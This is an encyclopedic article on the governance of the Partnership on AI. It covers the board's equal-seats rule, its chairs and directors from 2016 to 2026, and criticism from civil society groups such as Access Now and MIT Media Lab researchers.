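# The board of the Partnership on AI: chairs, members and criticism of its governance

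## How the board was set up, 2016 to 2017

The Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society (PAI) is a US nonprofit whose members study the effects of artificial intelligence and publish shared guidance on how to develop and use it. The members, which PAI calls Partners, include technology companies, universities, foundations and advocacy groups. Most have no seat on the small board of directors that oversees the organisation. PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and nonprofit organisations. The main dispute about its governance is whether this has given nonprofits as much influence as companies.

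### The announcement of September 2016

Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google (together with DeepMind, its London AI laboratory) announced PAI on 28 September 2016 at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York. Their press release, reprinted in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), gave PAI the aims of advancing public understanding of AI and formulating best practices for the field. PAI would publish its research under an open licence and did not intend to lobby governments. The companies would contribute money and research resources, and would share the leadership with outsiders such as academics and user advocates. They also promised equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate board members, and named the first non-corporate members four months later.

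In the meantime the companies ran PAI by themselves. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind served as interim co-chairs. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) listed four other leaders: Francesca Rossi of IBM, Ralf Herbrich of Amazon, Greg Corrado of Google and Yann LeCun of Facebook. Google and DeepMind each supplied one of these six people, but they were to share one seat on the permanent board. *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (Parloff, 2016) reported that the board would have ten members, one for each of the five companies and the rest from academia and nonprofits, and that someone from DeepMind would hold Google's seat.

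Horvitz argued for this design in an interview for Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. He said PAI would be a "fiercely independent" nonprofit, with people from policy, law and science to balance the companies on its board. The companies had pledged an undisclosed sum to support it for several years. In *Partnership on AI*, a letter to prospective Partners, Horvitz and Suleyman (2017) promised "balanced governance by diverse stakeholders" and said the Partners would determine what PAI did.

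The Partnership on AI's *About Us* page dates PAI's formal establishment to late 2016. But PAI's Form 990 for 2020 (the public annual return of a US nonprofit), *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), gives 2017 as the year of formation and the District of Columbia as the legal domicile. The companies evidently announced the organisation before creating the legal entity.

### The board of January 2017

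PAI named its first full board on 27 January 2017, in a statement reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017). PAI called the body a Board of Trustees, but its members are called directors in later documents. Apple, which had worked with the group since before the September announcement, joined as the sixth founding company. To keep the number of company and non-company seats equal, the planned board grew from ten members to twelve. All twelve would have equal voting rights and hold their first meeting in San Francisco on 3 February.

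Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Apple Joins Amazon, Google, Facebook in Partnership on AI* (2017) listed the job titles of most of the board members from companies. Ravipati's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* listed those of Apple's Tom Gruber and the six new members from outside the companies.

| Director | Employer and post in January 2017 | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Corrado | Google, director of AI research | Company (seat shared with DeepMind) |
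| Tom Gruber | Apple, head of advanced development for Siri | Company |
| Ralf Herbrich | Amazon, managing director of a development centre | Company |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft, technical fellow and research laboratory director | Company |
| Yann LeCun | Facebook, director of AI research | Company |
| Francesca Rossi | IBM, research scientist | Company |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI, research scientist | Nonprofit |
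| Jason Furman | Peterson Institute for International Economics, senior fellow | Nonprofit |
| Subbarao Kambhampati | Arizona State University, professor of computer science; president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | Nonprofit |
| Deirdre Mulligan | University of California, Berkeley, associate professor in the School of Information | Nonprofit |
| Carol Rose | American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts, executive director | Nonprofit |
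| Eric Sears | MacArthur Foundation, senior program officer | Nonprofit |

Amodei, then at OpenAI, held a nonprofit seat in 2017. PAI's January statement named him among six "Independent" members, and its May statement referred to "six nonprofit board members" and listed OpenAI, with the AAAI and the ACLU, among the existing nonprofit Partners. Lists of the early board often group him with the company representatives because OpenAI is now a large commercial developer and he went on to run another, Anthropic. Counting him that way would make the board's split seven to five instead of six to six.

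One of the six directors meant to balance the companies worked for OpenAI, which Ravipati described as a nonprofit supported by two of those companies, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, among others. In the January 2017 statement, "independent" meant only that a director did not come from a founding company. PAI used the word differently on its tax return for 2020, where it counted all ten voting directors as independent, including company employees, because the form's test is roughly whether a director takes money from the nonprofit itself.

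The nonprofit members, whom International Business Times called "non-industry trustees", were two professors, one of whom also led a scientific society; an economist at a think tank; a foundation officer; a researcher at an AI laboratory; and Rose, a civil liberties advocate. If civil society means advocacy, rights and community organisations, Rose was its only representative and had one of the board's twelve votes.

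In May 2017, PAI admitted twenty-two new Partners, fourteen of them nonprofit. They included Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, UNICEF, Intel, Sony and Salesforce. Nonprofits now outnumbered companies among the Partners by seventeen to fifteen, counting Google and DeepMind separately. The new Partners' representatives were to work with the board, but its twelve seats did not change.

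### How the rules work

PAI makes its governing documents available to the public on reasonable request, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024. Its *Transparency and Governance* page has the fullest public summary of the bylaws.

The equal-seats rule requires as many sitting directors from for-profit companies as from not-for-profit organisations. It classifies directors by the legal form of their organisation, regardless of who funds it or whether it campaigns, does research or gives grants.

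Google and DeepMind share one seat, which passes between them from year to year. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, so two seats would have given one owner two votes. Corrado took the seat in January 2017, so the announced board did not include Suleyman, though he was a founding co-chair. PAI's return for 2017, summarised in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, lists Suleyman as a director but not Corrado. This is consistent with a rotation but doesn't show when it happened, because the same list includes two directors who joined only in November 2018. The return also lists the interim co-chairs' successors, Horvitz as chair and Sears as vice chair. Horvitz remained chair for years.

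In exchange for its backing, Apple received the right to appoint one of its employees to the board, SiliconANGLE reported at the time. The Partnership on AI (PAI) wrote in *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* (2018) that individuals represented the founding companies under "term-limited appointments on behalf of their institutions", but it did not give the length of a term. When Gruber and LeCun stepped down that November, Apple and Facebook each had a replacement ready and kept their seats.

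PAI recruited the nonprofit directors, looking for people with backgrounds in civil society, universities and philanthropy. Three of the six (Furman, Mulligan and Sears) worked for institutions that were not on the May 2017 list of Partners. The nonprofit seats look more like personal appointments than institutional ones. A founding company could therefore expect to be represented on the board for as long as it stayed in PAI, while PAI's published rules gave an organisation such as the ACLU no comparable claim.

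PAI loosened this arrangement about five years after its founding. The Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* announced that company seats were no longer reserved for the founding companies. Until then, a company like Intel or Sony could join PAI and pay its yearly contribution with no prospect of a seat. The board also planned to grow to eighteen members over three years with the help of a Nominations Committee, which Rose chaired. The announcement guaranteed a "multistakeholder balance" of directors, a weaker commitment than the "equal number" on the governance page.

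The board must approve every new Partner by a vote of the directors. Companies and other organisations may apply at any time of year, and a company that joins makes an annual charitable contribution. The board also guides and approves PAI's overall research and strategic framework. It has authority over the budget through what PAI calls its fiduciary capacity, meaning that the directors are legally responsible for how the organisation uses its money. The directors appoint the executive director and, according to the return for 2024, set that person's pay using market data and record the process in their minutes.

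The directors made early use of their strategic power at a two-day retreat in Chicago in the spring of 2017. They decided to set up working groups on particular topics and industries, a fellowship for people from civil society, a prize for research papers and a series of "grand challenges".

Directors do not decide the substance or outcome of PAI's individual projects. PAI says this rule keeps them from dictating results, even when a recommendation runs against the profit interests of the founding companies. The rule protects the staff and Partners who write the guidance, but whoever approves the research framework still has a say in which questions PAI takes up. A company with an awkward product may care more about that than about the wording of a report. The rule also prevents civil liberties advocates on the board from toughening a recommendation, just as it prevents company directors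 from weakening one.

In the original design, an Executive Steering Committee would guide, commission and evaluate activities within limits the board set, so it would be much closer than the board to the content of the work. PAI said in January 2017 that it wanted balanced representation at the "leadership, executive, and operations levels", but the equal-seats rule, as PAI summarises it, covers only the board.

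Directors are also subject to a conflict-of-interest policy. Anyone with a financial interest in a proposed transaction or arrangement must disclose it to the board or to the committee considering it. This wording covers a director whose employer wants to sell something to PAI. It is less suited to the more likely case, in which PAI drafts guidance that would cost the director's employer money.

### Votes and resources

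On a board of twelve, seven votes make a majority, so six company directors or six nonprofit directors voting together need one more vote from the other side. The companies therefore could not admit a Partner or adopt a strategy if all six nonprofit directors were opposed. This assumes that everyone attends and that a simple majority decides. If two nonprofit directors miss a meeting, the companies outnumber the nonprofits six to four. PAI's public summary doesn't mention a quorum or a casting vote for the chair, though the promise of equal voting rights makes a casting vote less likely.

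The arithmetic also works only if each side votes as a bloc, which is doubtful. The six companies compete with one another, and an economist, a foundation officer and an AI researcher may well disagree about what PAI should do. A single nonprofit director siding with the companies would give them a majority.

Equal representation gives the company and nonprofit directors each a veto, which is most useful to whichever group is content with things as they are. If the nonprofit directors wanted PAI to begin work on a technology that several of the companies sell, they would have to persuade at least one company director, while the company directors could block the proposal with a tied vote.

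Equal board seats also did not mean equal resources. The founding companies promised to provide money and research capacity, and their directors came from organisations with large AI research departments and first-hand knowledge of the systems under discussion. Mulligan and Kambhampati could match much of that expertise, but a small advocacy group that joins several working groups has to cover them all with a handful of staff, while a company can assign a different specialist to each. PAI's founders seem to have recognised this problem. One of their published goals was to ensure that stakeholders had the "knowledge, resources, and overall capacity to participate fully", and the fellowship that the board approved in Chicago was for people at nonprofits who wanted to work on AI.

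PAI's first executive director, Terah Lyons, nevertheless cited the equal representation of for-profit and not-for-profit members on its board when she offered PAI to policymakers as a source of expertise. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017), which reported on the new Partners of May 2017, left open how much influence groups such as the ACLU and Human Rights Watch would have over PAI's direction, particularly on issues that could conflict with the business interests of its company members.

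## Criticism from civil society and Access Now's resignation, 2018 to 2020

### Ochigame's account from the MIT Media Lab

In December 2019, The Intercept published *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, a detailed account of PAI from inside a Partner organisation. Its author, Rodrigo Ochigame, had spent fourteen months as a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, in the AI ethics group of its director, Joichi Ito. Ochigame left in August 2019, just after Ito acknowledged taking money from the financier Jeffrey Epstein. The article argued that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" because they would accept voluntary principles or mild technical rules but resisted bans. PAI was one of its main examples.

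The dispute concerned risk assessment tools, statistical models that use facts about a defendant, such as criminal history, to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges can consult these estimates when they decide whether to release someone or keep them in jail until trial. A California law, Senate Bill 10, was to abolish cash bail and expand the use of such tools. It also required the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to address bias in the tools.

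In November 2018 PAI's staff asked academic Partners to contribute to a joint statement to the Judicial Council, writing that "there is room to impact this legislation". PAI had said at its launch that it did not intend to lobby governments. Ochigame accepted that the statement might not meet the legal definition of lobbying but still considered it an attempt to influence legislation.

Ochigame and three colleagues objected to the draft the next month. Their research had led them to oppose the tools altogether, and they thought the draft treated bias as a technical fault that better data could repair. One colleague warned in an email to Ito and others that the statement seemed to "validate" the tools. Another wrote that having the ACLU, MIT and other nonprofits as members made PAI look legitimate, and added, "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI." The group urged Ito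 to quit PAI. One of them suggested that the lab's contribution to PAI go instead to organisations that did stronger work on criminal justice.

Ito shared some of their concern. He told David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, that he did not think industry groups represented civil society well, and that in PAI "they water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that work badly. In January 2019 Ochigame joined a meeting between Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, PAI's founding co-chair. By Ochigame's account, they discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though both said they had started with better intentions. Neither Ito nor Suleyman answered requests for comment on the article. The Media Lab remained a member of PAI.

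The emails are good evidence of what researchers at one Partner thought at the time, but weaker evidence of why the draft was worded as it was. Ochigame and the colleagues already opposed the tools. The article includes no comment from PAI and doesn't identify any company that asked for softer wording. Ito's "they" could mean PAI's staff, the companies or other Partners.

Another objection to the remark that no nonprofit had any power is that Carol Rose of the ACLU had a vote on the board, though directors had no control over the wording of the statement.

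### PAI's report on the tools

PAI published its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* on 26 April 2019. PAI's staff wrote it with suggestions or text from 30 to 40 Partners, and warned readers not to attribute its views to any particular member. The "final version" of the California statement that Ochigame criticised was probably this report or something very close to it. PAI's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), has the same list of topics and almost the same sentence about hearings that Ochigame quoted.

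PAI set ten requirements for the tools and believed that no existing tool would meet proper standards on all of them. One problem is that the data record arrests and convictions, which are an imperfect guide to who has committed a crime. Police are much more likely to arrest Black Americans than white Americans for possessing marijuana, although the two groups use it at similar rates. A tool trained on arrests therefore partly predicts whom the police will arrest.

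PAI also objected to tools that combine the risks of a missed court date and a new arrest in one score, because the two have different causes and call for different responses. Risk levels can also mislead judges. In a study of one tool with five levels, only 35 percent of defendants at the highest level missed court or were arrested again before trial. PAI's other requirements covered training for judges, public access to the data and methods, a defendant's ability to contest a score, and independent audits.

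PAI recommended that policymakers either avoid using the tools in decisions to jail people or find ways to meet the ten requirements through future standards. Ochigame does not mention the advice to avoid the tools. He quotes PAI's statement that many experts thought a score alone could never justify detention without an individual hearing, and calls it a "meek concession". Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit Partner that had criticised the tools in California, said in PAI's press release that Upturn knew of no US jurisdiction close to meeting the requirements.

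Even so, the Media Lab researchers had a point, because setting minimum requirements for "responsible deployment" implied that responsible deployment was possible. PAI recorded that many members feared authorities would choose standards that were easy to meet. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that had helped to introduce pretrial tools, welcomed the report four days after it came out, though it would have found it harder to support a call for abolition. In its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), it agreed with PAI's principles and continued to defend "validated, evidence-based" tools.

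The position on hearings was not very demanding either, since PAI noted that some makers of the tools shared parts of it. Two Partners, Upturn and the AI Now Institute, had gone further on their own, joining civil rights groups in telling California that resembling a high-risk group could not show that a particular defendant needed to be in jail.

The compromise may have come from disagreement among the contributors rather than pressure from companies. Peter Eckersley, who worked on the report at PAI, wrote on his homepage that the group did not agree on whether such systems could ever be appropriate but did agree on the requirements. People who wanted to abolish the tools and people who hoped to improve them could both support those requirements.

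The companies also had little at stake. Ochigame pointed out that none of PAI's major firms sold pretrial tools, while Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon all operated in the much larger market for facial recognition. The report is therefore a poor test of whether PAI would oppose something its founders sold. VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI algorithms aren't ready to automate pretrial bail hearings* described the report as one of PAI's first public stands and noted that Microsoft's and Amazon's sales of facial recognition seemed to have attracted more headlines. Alice Xiang, a researcher at PAI, told VentureBeat that PAI had chosen pretrial tools deliberately.

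A year later PAI took a firmer line on a similar subject. It argued that prison officials should not use PATTERN, an algorithm that predicts federal prisoners' risk of rearrest, to choose whom to send home during the COVID-19 pandemic. US Attorney General William Barr wanted officials to consider PATTERN scores in these decisions. An earlier version of the algorithm had given the lowest risk rating to 30 percent of white men and 7 percent of Black men.

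PAI seems not to have replied publicly to Ochigame's article. Six weeks later, its *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) repeated a principle from the pretrial report, that Partners "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate". This rules out control by a single company, but it doesn't show whether staff gave some Partners' comments more weight than others'. An outsider could judge that only by comparing the drafts with the comments. The article continued to circulate among academics, and Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) reprinted it in *Economies of Virtue*, a collection on AI ethics.

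### Access Now joins and resigns

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined PAI in May 2019, less than three weeks after PAI published the pretrial report. PAI announced the admission of Access Now and eight other organisations, including the Human Rights Data Analysis Group and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in *New Partners To Strengthen Global Community of Practice* (2019).

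Access Now hoped to help establish evidence-based policies and to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It regarded ethical principles as only a first step and thought governments had to back them with binding safeguards. Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now already sat on the European Union's expert group on AI, and the organisation saw PAI as a chance to continue that work on a broader scale. It considered a "balanced mix of business and civil society representatives" essential.

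Some of this went beyond what PAI had offered. PAI publishes voluntary guidance and, as far as its public rules show, can't compel a member to follow it.

Access Now resigned on 13 October 2020, seventeen months after joining. In its letter to PAI's leaders, it said it had learned from conversations with other members but had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It added that it had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.

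Access Now also complained that PAI's members held such different views that PAI's publications were not useful for Access Now's priorities. It wanted human rights impact assessments and "red lines", including a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. It recognised that PAI could not adopt this position, and preferred to put its effort into pursuing bans, which more governments were becoming open to.

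The letter does not mention board seats or funding. Some of its complaints concern how PAI ran itself, while others could apply to any organisation that seeks agreement between technology companies and their critics.

### Civil society's role

The Partnership on AI (PAI) had 48 nonprofit Partners and 23 industry Partners in January 2020, and 52 and 17 respectively by February 2021, four months after Access Now's resignation. The January nonprofit count excludes two broadcasters that PAI later classified as media. A little of the change came from reclassification, as PAI had moved a university laboratory into the nonprofit group and the New York Times out of the industry group. The equal-seats rule still applied to the board.

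But the "nonprofit" category included scientific societies, think tanks and the foundation of a software trade association, so its growth is weak evidence about the position of rights groups. Amnesty International and UNI Global Union, a trade union organisation, dropped off the list in the same period as Access Now. Several of the newcomers, such as Full Fact and First Draft, worked on misinformation.

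Some civil society groups had a prominent role in PAI's projects. WITNESS (2018), a human rights organisation focused on video, announced on joining that it would co-chair a new working group, starting with AI and the media. Its programme director, Sam Gregory, later praised PAI's work on preparing for manipulated media. Access Now gave no example of a role that had shrunk, so its complaint is hard to test.

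Even so, this part of the letter bears most directly on governance. Advocacy groups joined PAI to influence its work, but equal board seats could not guarantee that influence.

### Company behaviour

PAI's executive director, Terah Lyons, responded to the resignation in an interview with VentureBeat (2020). She said PAI was working closely with companies to adjust their behaviour, but that changing industry practice took a lot of time and PAI had been running programmes for only two years. VentureBeat reported that she hoped the work would produce results over the next year.

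Lyons cited the participation of companies such as Facebook and Microsoft in a competition to detect deepfakes, or realistic fake videos made with AI. She also said PAI's work on fairness, accountability and transparency had influenced how companies handled these questions internally, but declined to name the companies that had taken part.

This was thin evidence, because a company can enter a competition without changing a product or consulting a rights group, and outsiders can't check changes at companies PAI won't name. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of facial recognition to US police in June 2020, but they did so during mass protests, and VentureBeat did not credit PAI. Access Now's complaint was fair, given the public evidence when it resigned.

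A year later, Partnership on AI's *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021) described workshops on the treatment of people who prepare data for AI systems. Participants included staff from IBM, Intel, Microsoft and OpenAI, and PAI then discussed the findings in internal meetings with several industry Partners. These meetings came closer to what Lyons had promised, though PAI did not name any company that had changed its practices as a result.

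Governance could have helped somewhat, for instance if PAI had required companies to respond to civil society's comments as a condition of membership. But companies join voluntarily and can leave, so any similar organisation would struggle to make them do something expensive.

### Facial recognition

In 2020 PAI produced an educational resource on facial recognition for policymakers and the public but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. According to VentureBeat, members such as the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had led or supported bans, while two other members, Amazon and Microsoft, were among the best-known vendors. PAI could not have called for a ban with the agreement of all of them. Any consensus-based body with the same members would have had this problem, even if companies had provided none of its money and held none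 of its board seats.

However, PAI sometimes acted without consensus. In the pretrial report, it set out widely held views, acknowledged where members disagreed and said that it wasn't speaking for any one of them. It could have done the same for facial recognition. Lyons said that PAI considered each topic separately to see where it could have the most impact, and that it would not always be best placed to take a stance.

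The board approves PAI's research framework, so the choice of which questions PAI takes a stance on is a matter of governance. By October 2020 PAI had criticised pretrial tools, opposed the use of PATTERN and asked governments to make it easier for AI researchers to get visas. None of these positions seems to have threatened a founding company's sales, but a ban on facial recognition would have.

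The contrast fits Ochigame's argument that companies resist restrictions on what they sell. It could also have arisen because PAI's experts agreed more about pretrial tools than about facial recognition. There is no public evidence that a company director blocked a position on facial recognition.

### Other departures

Access Now's resignation did not lead to a mass exit. The Partnership on AI had 95 Partners, 53 of them nonprofit, according to its annual report for 2021. The table compares the member lists of January 2020 and February 2021 with the list for 2025.

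| Organisation | January 2020 | February 2021 | 2025 | Stated reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access Now | Yes | No | No | Civil society's role, company behaviour and differences over policy |
| Amnesty International | Yes | No | No | None found |
| UNI Global Union | Yes | No | No | None found |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Yes | Yes | No | None found |
| Human Rights Watch | No | No | No | None found |
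| Baidu | Yes | No | No | Membership cost and financial pressure |
| ACLU | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| AI Now Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Article 19 | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| WITNESS | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| MIT Media Lab | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Human Rights Watch joined in May 2017 and apparently left before Access Now did. It was missing from PAI's list of members by January 2020, although VentureBeat still described it as a member that October. VentureBeat also called Amnesty a member, but it may have been wrong about Human Rights Watch, so its article doesn't establish that Amnesty left after Access Now. The EFF stayed until at least February 2021.

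These groups may not all have left for Access Now's reasons. In PAI's annual report of January 2020, Christina Colclough of UNI Global Union praised the "invaluable spaces" PAI offered for people to meet and learn, though her organisation was no longer on the list a year later.

Baidu, PAI's first Chinese member, had left by June 2020. Knight (2020) reported in the Wired article *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* that the company had cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressures. Lyons said that Baidu hoped to rejoin in 2021, but it does not appear on the later lists. Knight estimated that each company contributed a low to mid six-figure sum, a tiny fraction of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. He also pointed to worsening relations between the United States and China, but neither Baidu nor PAI gave this as a reason.

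Some of the organisations that stayed continued to work closely with PAI. In 2021, WITNESS and PAI brought together journalists, activists and researchers in Africa and South America to discuss who should have access to tools for detecting AI-manipulated media. But organisations that stay don't necessarily approve of PAI. The MIT Media Lab was still a Partner in 2025, years after its former director complained that PAI was watering down its advice.

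## Who chaired the board and who sat on it, 2017 to 2026

### Chairs and vice-chairs

Employees of the founding companies chaired PAI's board for its first nine and a half years. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft held the post longest, at first jointly with Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. Jerremy Holland of Apple succeeded Horvitz in October 2023, and Jatin Aythora of the BBC took over in March 2026.

| Period | Chair | Vice-chairs |
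|---|---|---|
| From September 2016 | Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) and Mustafa Suleyman (DeepMind), interim co-chairs | None known |
| Probably 2017 to October 2023 | Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) | Eric Sears (MacArthur Foundation) |
| October 2023 to March 2026 | Jerremy Holland (Apple) | Jatin Aythora (BBC), Joelle Pineau (Meta) |
| From March 2026 | Jatin Aythora (BBC) | Prem Natarajan (Capital One), Nicol Turner Lee (AI Equity Lab) |

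Horvitz probably became sole chair in 2017, when the permanent board began to meet, though PAI doesn't seem to have announced the change. ProPublica's summary of PAI's tax return for that year includes some people who joined later, so it shows only that he was chairing alone by about November 2018.

The Partnership on AI (2023) announced Holland's appointment on 4 October 2023. Holland, Apple's director of AI research, had sat on the board since 2018. Two vice-chairs replaced Sears: Aythora, the BBC's director of research and development, and Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research. Horvitz became chair emeritus, and he and Sears remained full directors until July 2024.

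After Pineau's promotion, company employees held two of the three leading posts. That changed with the line-up the Partnership on AI published on 25 March 2026. Aythora's vice-chairs were Prem Natarajan, chief scientist of the US bank Capital One, and Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab. None of the three worked for a founding company, although Natarajan had once held Amazon's seat.

Aythora was also the first chair from the nonprofit side, if the BBC counts as part of it. The headline of the Partnership on AI's announcement listed "the Nonprofit Sector" separately from the BBC. But the bylaws that the Partnership announced in July 2022 put public, nonprofit and academic organisations in one group and for-profit companies in the other.

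### The change of chief executive

The board has had to replace PAI's chief executive only once. In Partnership on AI's *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (2020), Horvitz announced on 16 December that Lyons would leave at the end of January 2021. Lyons, who had run PAI for three years, cited a new opportunity and personal commitments. Neither she nor Horvitz mentioned Access Now's resignation two months earlier.

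The board chose one of its own members, Rebecca Finlay, as acting executive director. She was a vice-president of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a PAI Partner, and had been a director since February 2020. Horvitz promised a global search for a permanent head. Finlay kept the job, and PAI's return for 2021 lists her as CEO. She came from the board's nonprofit side, but after her move it was unclear whether she still filled a nonprofit seat.

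### Arrivals and departures

PAI announced most new directors but often did not announce departures, so some departure dates in the table are approximate. The table combines PAI's announcements, dated from its news archive, with the names on its annual returns.

| Announced | Joined | Had left by then, or left at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2018 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela (Facebook), Jerremy Holland (Apple) | Yann LeCun, Tom Gruber |
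| 23 May 2019 | Angela Glover Blackwell (PolicyLink), Ayanna Howard (Georgia Institute of Technology) | Probably Dario Amodei, Subbarao Kambhampati, Deirdre Mulligan |
| 26 February 2020 | Rebecca Finlay (CIFAR), Thore Graepel (DeepMind), Prem Natarajan (Amazon) | Mustafa Suleyman, Ralf Herbrich |
| 18 August and 15 September 2022 | Jatin Aythora (BBC), Ben Coppin (DeepMind), William Covington (University of Washington), Angela Kane (International Institute for Peace), Joelle Pineau (Meta), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution) | Around 2022: Angela Glover Blackwell, Greg Corrado, Jason Furman, Ayanna Howard, Prem Natarajan, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela |
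| 4 October 2023 | Lama Nachman (Intel), Brittany Smith (OpenAI), Martin Tisné (AI Collaborative) | None known |
| 24 January 2024 | Rohit Prasad (Amazon) | None known |
| 24 July 2024 | Esha Bhandari (ACLU), Natasha Crampton (Microsoft), Vukosi Marivate (University of Pretoria), Lori McGlinchey (Ford Foundation), Prem Natarajan (Capital One), Suresh Venkatasubramanian (Brown University) | Eric Horvitz, Eric Sears, Carol Rose |
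| 14 August 2025 | Christina Colclough (The Why Not Lab), Roslyn Docktor (IBM), Helen King (Google DeepMind) | Ben Coppin, William Covington, Francesca Rossi |

The founding companies kept replacing their own directors after 2018. The Partnership on AI's *Welcoming New PAI Board Members* reports that Graepel took over Suleyman's "DeepMind seat" and Natarajan took over Herbrich's Amazon seat.

Corrado's departure is harder to date because Google and DeepMind shared his seat. The returns for 2017 and 2018 list Suleyman in his place, while the 2021 return lists Corrado again and the 2022 return does not. Coppin then held the seat for almost three years. DeepMind seems to have held the seat for most of the decade, although the Partnership on AI describes a yearly rotation.

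Amodei, Mulligan and Kambhampati appear on the 2017 return but on no later one. They probably left in 2018 or early 2019. Blackwell, whose organisation PolicyLink campaigns for racial and economic equity, and Howard, a robotics researcher, seem to have filled two of the three places in May 2019. Finlay probably filled the third nine months later.

The largest turnover came in 2022, after PAI changed its bylaws. PAI's *Distinguished International Leaders in Responsible AI and Tech Equity* introduced Aythora, Turner Lee and Pineau. A month later PAI named Coppin, Covington and Kane, a former United Nations disarmament chief. All six started in October. Amazon, which no longer had a reserved seat, appears to have had no director from then until Prasad joined in January 2024.

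Rose, of the ACLU of Massachusetts, last appears on the return for 2023. She must have left by July 2024, when the Partnership on AI added six directors to complete its planned expansion to eighteen, because counting her would bring the total above eighteen. Bhandari, from the national ACLU, joined in that round, so the ACLU kept a place on the board although it had no reserved seat. The MacArthur Foundation lost its place when Sears left, but the Ford Foundation gained one.

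PAI has not said how long a term lasts. Coppin and Covington completed their terms after just under three years, while Aythora and Turner Lee, who started in the same month, were still on the board in March 2026. This suggests renewable terms of about three years. Rossi, the last of the original twelve directors, stayed for eight and a half years.

It is less clear who took Rossi's place. The Partnership on AI announced in August 2025 that Docktor, IBM's vice president for technology and science policy, was joining the board with Colclough and King, and quoted her as "honored to join this board". But its *Annual Report 2025* counted only "two new board members" and named Colclough and King. Docktor may have left within months, but it seems more likely that the report omitted her by mistake, since IBM was still a Partner. No later list of directors confirms this.

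In May 2026, PAI's team page still showed the board as it was before August 2025. The March 2026 announcement named only the new leaders and Holland, who became chair emeritus. It did not make clear whether he remained a director, as Horvitz had, and did not mention Pineau.

### Counting the seats

Two versions of the team page list the whole board. The older one, Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team*, dates from about early 2021, when Finlay was acting executive director. It lists thirteen people, seven of them from companies: Quiñonero Candela, Corrado, Graepel, Holland, Horvitz, Natarajan and Rossi. Google and DeepMind shared a seat, so the companies had six. Blackwell, Furman, Howard, Rose and Sears came from outside the companies, and the thirteenth person was Finlay. The two sides had equal numbers of seats only if she counted as a nonprofit director.

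The later version of Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists eighteen directors. Nine worked for Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine came from the ACLU, the AI Collaborative, the BBC, Brookings, Brown, the Ford Foundation, the University of Pretoria, the University of Washington and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation.

This split is nine to nine if OpenAI is counted as a company and the BBC as a nonprofit. The 2022 bylaws support classifying the BBC that way. OpenAI had held a nonprofit seat in 2017, and counting it as a nonprofit again would give the nonprofits a lead of ten to eight. PAI has not published its classification, but the two sides were equal in both October 2023 and July 2024 if OpenAI is counted as a company.

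| Date | Companies | Nonprofits | Assumption or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 6 | 6 | OpenAI counts as a nonprofit |
| Return for 2018 | 6 | 3 | The list may be incomplete |
| February 2020 | 6 | 6 | Finlay still works for CIFAR |
| Early 2021 | 6 | 5 or 6 | Depends on whether Finlay counts |
| October 2022 | 5 | 6 | Amazon has no director |
| October 2023 | 7 | 7 | OpenAI counts as a company |
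| July 2024 | 9 | 9 | OpenAI counts as a company |
| August 2025 | 9 | 9 | Docktor took her seat and The Why Not Lab counts as a nonprofit |

If the 2018 list is complete, directors from companies outnumbered those from nonprofits two to one for a time, possibly until May 2019. That would have broken the equal-seats rule, which applies to sitting directors, unless the bylaws make an exception for vacancies. But PAI's lists are unreliable. The 2019 list omits Rose, who appears on the 2018 and 2020 lists, and the 2023 list still gives Horvitz as chair. There is no public evidence that the companies used such a majority to push anything through. In late 2022, nonprofit directors outnumbered company directors by one.

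The Partnership on AI (PAI) reported nineteen voting board members at the end of 2024, but its return names only the eighteen directors on the team page. The nineteenth was probably Finlay, the chief executive. As a paid employee, she would also be one of the two voting members whom PAI did not class as independent.

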